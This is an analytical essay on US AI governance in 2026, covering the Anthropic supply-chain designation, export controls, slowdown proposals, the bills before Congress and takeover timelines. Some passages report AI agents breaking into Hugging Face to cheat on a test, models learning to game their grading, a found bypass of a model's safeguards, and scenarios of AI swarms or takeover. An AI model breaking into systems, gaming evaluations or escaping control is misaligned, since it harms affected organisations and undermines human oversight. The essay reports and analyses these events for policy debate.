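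Regulators can also choose to regulate uses, models or companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) argues for rules that apply to large AI developers rather than to particular models or uses, which would leave most users and small open-source projects alone. Dean Ball, who later worked on technology policy at the White House, shares some of the critics' fear. He told Wiblin that premature rules might target rogue AI when the real problem was the concentration of power, and might make open-source alternatives harder to build.

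On ownership, Sanders wrote that his bill would let the federal government block company decisions that could harm Americans. Sacks's warning applies well to that proposal, since a government with such a veto could also use it for political ends. It applies less well to an idea Trump described favourably the same day, in which the public would share in the companies' success. Ma says the discussions centred on companies voluntarily giving shares to the government, which might pay the dividends to households. Non-voting shares would give officials little control over what AI tells people, but would give the government a financial reason to be lenient with companies it is supposed to regulate.

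A state monopoly would make nearly everything Sacks fears easier. Citizens would have no rival model to check answers against, no company could refuse an order, and the officials in charge would have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues consider a major risk factor for a coup. If one government held the monopoly worldwide, people would also have no freer country to compare with their own, and Caplan thought that comparison mattered most.

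None of these five controls limits what a government may do with AI that it buys. A country could reject licensing and still put facial recognition on every street. Anyone who mainly fears the state should therefore want laws that restrict it, such as requiring a warrant before the police search recordings with AI, or a human decision before an armed machine fires. Such laws would do more against surveillance and obedient machine soldiers than a promise to leave AI companies alone.

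## Government intervention in AI companies, 2026

The US government intervened in AI companies several times in 2026. In the largest dispute, the Defense Department objected to a company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which is almost the opposite of intervening because of warnings of catastrophe. If such warnings are the route to state control, we would expect governments to cite them among their reasons for intervening.

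### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than its other customers, including permission for offensive cyber operations, but it always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could kill without a human decision. The department didn't treat these limits as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

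That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous killing. Dario Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk to national security and shut it out of government work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits, on the seemingly contradictory ground that the company was essential to national security.

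Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. It was the first American company to receive such a designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

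### The government's case

Armed forces can't safely depend on a supplier that might withdraw a tool during an operation. Voters also choose the people who command the military, and they did not elect Amodei. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

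Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defended the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he argues that the military faces too much uncertainty when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

This is a good reason for the department to buy AI from another company, but a much weaker reason to forbid every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that the department could have switched suppliers. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change.

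Michael borrowed some of the vocabulary of AI risk. He called Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, a concern similar to the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear. But the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. Its remaining complaint, that it could not trust Anthropic, did not depend on any warning of catastrophe, and the two laws Hegseth used were about government purchasing.

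### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because each law sends challenges to a different one.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working as needed |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
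| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |
| Position afterwards | Designation struck down, government appeal expected | Designation in force, Anthropic seeking a rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also thought several facts were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the department had installed it, and the department tested each new model before using it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" to a contract. By April officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals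 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The appeals court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while it heard the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

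The D.C. Circuit's ruling in September relied on the broader wording of the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the company's good intentions were irrelevant. Anthropic might have no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department can't use an old version forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed summary of the opinion, also reports that the majority found no retaliation, because in its view the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

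The two courts therefore disagree about motive but not necessarily about the law. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The surviving designation is also more limited than the one Hegseth first announced. It allows the department to remove Claude from Pentagon systems and bar its use in department work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

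Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same threat. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

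Some organisations that fear state power saw a danger when the government punished Anthropic. The Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation joined a brief supporting the company, and Dean Ball joined a separate one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had objected in 2019 to OpenAI's unsupported hints that GPT-2 was dangerous, but people can doubt a company's warnings and still object when the government punishes it.

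The dispute is strong evidence that a democratic government will use its economic power to remove limits on military AI. It is weaker evidence that officials were planning mass surveillance, because they asked only for lawful uses. OpenAI accepted similar terms in a contract stating that current laws or policies did not allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but that protection could end if those laws or policies changed.

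### The order Trump did not sign

A warning played a much larger part in a proposed executive order on advanced models. Officials spent weeks negotiating the order after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking abilities. It would have let companies volunteer their models for testing by national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated their support.

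On 21 May Trump postponed the signing indefinitely, when some of the executives he had invited were already on their way to Washington. He said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes last-minute calls to the president from David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar in late March, reportedly feared that voluntary testing would work as a licence in practice, and that a later administration could make it compulsory.

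This is the ratchet that Jack Clark had described two years earlier. The worry is reasonable because a company may find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" test when the agency asking for it is also a customer. Some officials wanted more than voluntary testing. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had suggested a system like the one for approving new medicines, until the White House chief of staff publicly rebuked him.

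Even without the order, the companies remained subject to government intervention. According to press reports that Kahn cites, the White House had already blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, on national security grounds. Kahn calls this a kind of ad hoc licensing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, but the government examined the expansion of its access programme less closely.

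So officials had something like a veto without a licensing law, and they applied it unevenly. A written system with published criteria might have limited officials more than companies. The order Trump abandoned would not necessarily have had that effect, since it was voluntary and gave Anthropic no right of appeal. The later Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary.

Sacks's side also had less support among Republican voters than its success suggests. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its figure warrants some caution. But more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter asking for compulsory testing and approval.

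### Two weeks of export controls

In mid-June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Claude Fable 5, the version for general release. Somebody had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could expose some of Mythos's hacking abilities. Export controls restrict what foreigners can receive, but *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to disable Mythos for all users. The department told Anthropic on 26 June that it would relax the controls on Mythos. It lifted those on Fable on 30 June, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards.

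Anthropic itself had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and Fable differed from Mythos because of its safeguards. If those safeguards could fail, the government had a plausible reason to keep Fable from foreign attackers until somebody understood the fault. According to Politico, Amodei had already turned down a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

In a reversal of the usual roles, the government took the alarming view, while Anthropic said the fault exposed only some of the model's abilities and was not a universal way past its safeguards. More than 100 independent security experts signed a letter asking for the controls to end. They argued that the marginal risk was low because other AI models already offered the same abilities, and that defenders needed the tool to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the fault, but the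 experts' letter makes its position more credible.

This episode is the strongest support for the claim that warnings invite state control. An administration official told Politico that a company can't tell everyone its product "might destroy the world" and then expect the government to stay out. The remark shows that officials were willing to use Anthropic's warnings against it, but not that they needed to. They used an ordinary legal power over exports, and they acted after a specific fault that could help hackers. Kahn also thinks the administration relished the chance to punish a company it disliked.

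Dislike can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House and also had to wait. On 26 June it announced that it was holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government got this delay just by asking, which suggests that the legal form of a control matters less when companies have strong reasons to stay on good terms with it.

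For people outside the United States, the episode adds a danger that is mostly missing from the American debate about licensing. A foreign hospital or government that relies on an American model can lose access to it because of a decision in Washington, where it has no vote. Using several suppliers reduces this risk only if they are not all subject to the same export law. An open-weight model already running on local computers is harder to withdraw. This supports Howard's case for wide access, but it also means that a dangerous open-weight model cannot be recalled.

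### Two reasons for a public stake

Bernie Sanders's bill for 50% public ownership of AI companies and Trump's talk of a public "partnership" with them made news in early June. David Sacks opposed nationalisation because he feared a central government AI, but he blamed the companies for the appeal of nationalisation. *David Sacks has concerns about government equity in AI companies* (Nusca, 2026) quotes his complaint that the executives' predictions of job loss had damaged public trust and that "the chickens are coming home to roost".

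He may be right that frightening forecasts make public ownership more popular. But the warnings he named were about jobs, which is an economic argument for sharing the profits. Sanders, a democratic socialist, would probably have favoured public ownership without a warning about AI. But the bill's veto over company decisions did have a safety purpose. Trump gave a different reason, saying that if Americans could benefit from AI's success, they would "like it better".

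Trump's version would not depend on a belief in catastrophe, and he later called AI risks a hoax. In June both ideas were still proposals, and Trump expected to discuss his with the companies the following week. Sacks, who had been one of the president's senior advisers on AI until about ten weeks earlier, also said that a "corporate-government fusion" was already in progress.

### The cryptography request

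The newest case concerns states' long-standing desire to read other people's messages. In early December the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The published accounts describe no legal order behind the request.

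The companies had themselves told the government about weaknesses their models had found. On 5 December they published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

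A short delay in publishing an attack could be justified, because banks, hospitals and governments need time to replace a broken code, and publishing too early would help criminals first. But an agency that also spies has a reason to keep a weakness secret for longer than defenders need. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued for disclosing carefully without slowing research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

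A warning came before the request, but it was a technical report about particular weaknesses, not a forecast of catastrophe. An intelligence agency would have been just as interested if human mathematicians had found the weaknesses. If the companies had kept quiet to avoid government attention, the people responsible for repairing those codes would have lost time.

### When sceptics hold the power

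Several people who had dismissed the warnings held office during these interventions. Sacks was still AI czar when Hegseth designated Anthropic, though nothing published so far shows he took part in the decision. JD Vance, the vice president, had worried as a senator in 2024 that "preemptive overregulation" would entrench the largest technology companies. Hegseth's January memorandum on military AI had a section titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The administration still used purchasing law, export controls and private requests to influence what AI companies sold and to whom.

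The claim that warnings are the route to state control is therefore too strong. A government that distrusts the warnings can still want the technology, which gives it its own reasons to control the companies. But a company's warnings can draw officials' attention and give them a justification for intervening, as happened with Mythos in May and Fable in June. Both warnings concerned cyberattacks, for which the evidence was good, so it would be odd to blame Anthropic for inflating the threat.

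The case still gives opponents of licensing some support. According to Lin's order, the sanctions could have cost Anthropic several billion dollars in 2026, a serious loss but one it could afford. If Anthropic had needed a licence to release any model, nearly all its revenue would have been at risk. Δ*q*, the added chance of lasting repression, may therefore be larger than it looks when a licensing law is considered alone.

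Congress could also reduce the government's existing powers directly. For instance, it could rewrite the 2018 law so that it applies only to deception or sabotage, as Henderson thinks it already does, or put a short time limit on emergency export controls over AI models unless officials publish evidence of the danger.

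## Calls to slow down and the "hoax" reply, July to December 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI said that its own models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. A week later, 1,224 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to prepare for slowing AI down. By September, President Trump had joined the dispute and called the danger a hoax.

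### The letter, the resignation and the essay

The letter asked Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the tools were for a slowdown "if it ever becomes necessary". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks this restraint let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger was. Unlike the 2023 statement, the letter proposed a first step towards a remedy and didn't mention extinction.

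Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter. So did Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI and had earlier warned that premature rules might worsen the concentration of power. Ball said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. In an early tally, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, so the letter is poor evidence of what a typical employee believes.

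Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was too soft. He argued that a bridge would be closed at once if experts disagreed about whether its chance of disaster was 2–20% or above 90%. He is right that people accept very little risk from a bridge, but engineers can calculate the load on a bridge, and nobody has a comparable method for AI.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI and thought both were too focused on beating each other. His main fear was AI that improves itself. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his prediction of superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire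 real power and resources". Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) points out that others had said much the same before him. But Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He therefore had less to gain from hype than a company preparing to sell shares, so his warning deserves more weight than the company's, though it is good evidence only that he believes what he said.

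Four days later, Amodei himself called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

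He proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He wanted developers to have time to study and fix their models, but he didn't want training to stop. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

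The botnet forecast is specific enough to check between March and September 2027, although he said "could", so a year without such an event would not refute it. It also assumes that the next swarm would be as misaligned as the last one. In the earlier formula *p* = *k* × *m*, he expects *k* (the chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe) to rise quickly while *m* (the chance that it would try and nobody would stop it) stays the same. Planning for that is reasonable, but companies have had a strong reason to lower *m* since July.

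### The "hoax" posts and the AI Force

Trump responded on 14 September, writing that talk of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", according to ABC News. He suggested that the people asking for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he calls a hoax too. The same day, he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an on-stage interview at a technology conference. Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over", Basu reports. Huang also considers the risks overblown, and his company would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed.

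The climate comparison does not help Trump's argument, because global temperatures have risen broadly as climate scientists predicted. A sceptic would do better to stress that climate scientists have well-tested physics and more than a century of measurements, while people who forecast an AI catastrophe have neither.

Trump's own statements also suggest that he saw some danger. In the same series of posts, he took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Within a week he had announced an "AI Force", which he likened to the Space Force, while still calling the fears a hoax (ABC News, *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'*, 2026). He promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth (Ma, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*, 2026), but he also said that "we will also be looking for BAD" (Graham, *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to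 boost industry*, 2026). If the government looks for bad AI without publishing a definition of it, companies have to guess what officials will object to.

David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. Some of the coordination is public. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of the July letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Coordination does not show that the warnings were false, and the rest of the theory has less support. The letter came a week after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, which explains its timing at least as well as an election more than three months away.

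### Can a company slow down alone?

Sacks made a better argument about responsibility. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he called the fears "a panic" and said safety was up to the developers. By that reasoning, AI company heads who think they are moving too fast can slow down without anyone's permission.

The usual answer is that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by acting selfishly even though both would be better off if they cooperated. The invented payoffs below are for one company with one rival.

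| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | 2 | 4 |
| Company slows down | 1 | 3 |

The company gets one more point by racing than by slowing down, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 points each, even though each would get 3 if both slowed down.

The dilemma disappears if racing harms the company itself enough. If a racing company expected to lose 1.5 points from accidents and lost trust, racing would be worth 0.5 or 2.5 points, and slowing down would be better in both columns. Accidents do cause such losses. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, forced OpenAI to pause some of its training. Amodei (2026) also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that careful companies attract better recruits, which pushes their rivals to copy them.

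Anthropic CEO Amodei disclosed on 30 November that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build a better one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

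Sacks is right that a company can slow down by itself, and the claim that no company can risk doing so is too strong. But Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and Anthropic adopted a wait about a fifth as long. A leading company can give up a few weeks of its lead but is much less likely to give up all of it, and a company in second place has no lead to give up.

Sacks's argument is weakest on agreements between companies. A company can slow down alone without permission, but rivals who agree to limit their output risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, so the companies are partly asking for permission.

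That request should also worry anyone who fears cartels. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and doubts that the industry should police itself. An agreed slowdown could preserve the leader's position, whatever its motives. This is a reason for someone other than the companies to set the pace, which is a problem for critics who distrust the government as well as the companies.

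The White House chose to let AI companies police themselves. On 29 September, at a meeting with Trump, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Amodei called it "a start". The same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models broke into other companies' computers. If that report is right, it is strong evidence against relying on a promise alone.

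### Failed predictions and frightening language

An older objection is that people have always predicted doom and been wrong. This counts somewhat against forecasters who keep moving their dates, but very little against a modest estimate of a rare event. Suppose one theory gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe per decade and another gives 0.1%. A decade without a catastrophe had a 90% chance under the first theory and a 99.9% chance under the second. After such a decade, somebody who began by thinking the two equally likely should lower the probability of the first only from 50% to about 47%. The systems of the past decade were also much weaker than today's, so their failure to cause a catastrophe is poor evidence about stronger ones.

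Narrower predictions are a fairer test, and here Amodei, now the best-known advocate of slowing down, gives the critics some support. He now says that the 2023 proposal for a pause "made little sense", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If governments had imposed the moratorium that the pause letter asked for, they would have used a great deal of power for what he considers a small benefit. A defender of the pause could reply that governments might have used the time to build the tools for pacing that the July letter says are still missing.

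Apocalyptic language might also do harm even if the warning is sincere. A frightened person may give up on the future, or decide that attacking an AI company's staff or buildings is self-defence. The audience is so large that even a tiny fraction matters. If one in ten million of the views of Coxon's post had come from someone prepared to act violently, that would be about a dozen people. The rate is hypothetical, but Bostrom applied the same reasoning to weapons.

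The risk of inciting violence is a reason to choose words carefully, condemn violence plainly and avoid describing individual engineers as murderers. But it isn't evidence that the warning is false, and keeping quiet about a real danger would also do harm. The argument for coordination also counts against violence, because if no single company can stop the race, an attack on one company won't stop it either. The other side should take the same care, since a president who tells his followers about a "SICK conspiracy" that pleases only China also gives unstable people someone to blame.

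### What each proposal would let the state do

By December the proposals ranged from voluntary promises to a criminal ban. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress received two more bills on frontier AI in early December, when another was already being revised. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest, as it would require developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model.

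| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Power for the state |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Accept outside evaluators and board oversight | None in law |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit | None, unless a government enforces the agreement |
| Amodei's plan | Assess risks, accept outside tests and resident evaluators, and wait before using a much stronger model to build the next | Can block risky training |
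| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Can refuse a licence |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Stop advanced development and never build superintelligence | Can prosecute, and runs a new department |

The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the Sanders bill would criminalise today's AI. This problem is hard to avoid in any such ban. If the law defines the forbidden traits narrowly, a developer may have built something dangerous before the law applies. A definition broad enough to catch danger early will cover products that millions of people already use, and the harm done by the remedy (*C*) then includes the loss of those products' benefits. A permanent ban would also need ever closer surveillance as computing gets cheaper, as Jeremy Howard argued in 2023. Casar has since described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority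 for the next Congress. That would leave most products alone, but inspectors would have to examine companies' research to enforce it.

Amodei published his plan on 30 November. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". His most unusual idea is the waiting period. If a company completed a much stronger model every 120 days and did nothing useful for the next one while it waited, a 14-day wait would slow its progress by about 10%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 33–43%. The true effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model.

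The power to block training would cover dangers that licensing only a model's release would miss, including accidents during internal tests. It would also let officials stop a model before anyone outside the company had seen it, so the public would struggle to judge whether safety was the real reason. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, but his earlier complaint about delay is more relevant, since a company might have to wait for the government.

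On the same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to *The Next Web*, their suggested yardstick came from Pachocki and is called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, ... *pₙ*, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × ... × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*)

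A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a model that predicts better has a lower one. A limit based on this single number would leave officials little room for favouritism, which should appeal to people who fear their discretion. But Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected the limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became better at hacking.

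None of the stronger proposals is close to becoming law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house. Londono (2026) sees the likely veto as a chance for lighter rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Cato Institute). Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's plan outside his own company (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

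Meanwhile, the executive branch has kept expanding its own role. The AI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It has apparently been renamed the SI Force, after Trump ordered officials to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". Hashim and colleagues remark that the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A company waiting to release a model may therefore need a licence in practice even without the Act, which would put the rules in writing.

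### Takeover within three years, or a slower transformation

How much power a government needs depends partly on how soon the danger arrives, and well-informed people still disagree about the timing. In November Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Forbes Australia* reported that he fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

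The agents that broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test behaved much as Christiano's theory predicts, which supports his account of the cause more than his date. A takeover would also require models to outwit people trying to stop them, over a long period and in unfamiliar conditions. METR thought Anthropic's mid-July models were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Christiano gave no figure for "high", so his warning will be hard to judge even in November 2029.

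Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* in the same month. Unlike critics who say the technology is overhyped, they call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that automated research ends in superintelligence, and they expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended ones.

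Much of their disagreement with Christiano is about that gap. Taking power from humanity would be an extremely open-ended task. If skill at mathematics and code carries over to strategy and persuasion, his three-year timeline becomes more plausible. If it doesn't, AI could go on proving famous theorems for years without becoming able to take power. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. METR found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but also that none of the evaluations it designed was useful.

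The three researchers want institutional reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience has a small *C*, and much of it would be worth having even if Christiano is wrong. But if organisations change slowly, as the researchers themselves argue, then hospitals, banks and governments will also be slow to become resilient, and three years may not be enough.

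### What the public believes

The public's views are closer to those of the people asking for a slowdown than to the president's. AP-NORC's October 2026 survey is headlined *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, most Republican voters also backed giving the government power to block models, though the question was about national security, and few people would say no to that.

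These answers don't show that most people expect extinction. People may think AI is moving too fast because of jobs, cheating at school or a nearby data centre, and participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated immediate harms as more likely. A majority that wants slower progress might be content with outside auditors or support a ban, and these would give the government very different amounts of power.
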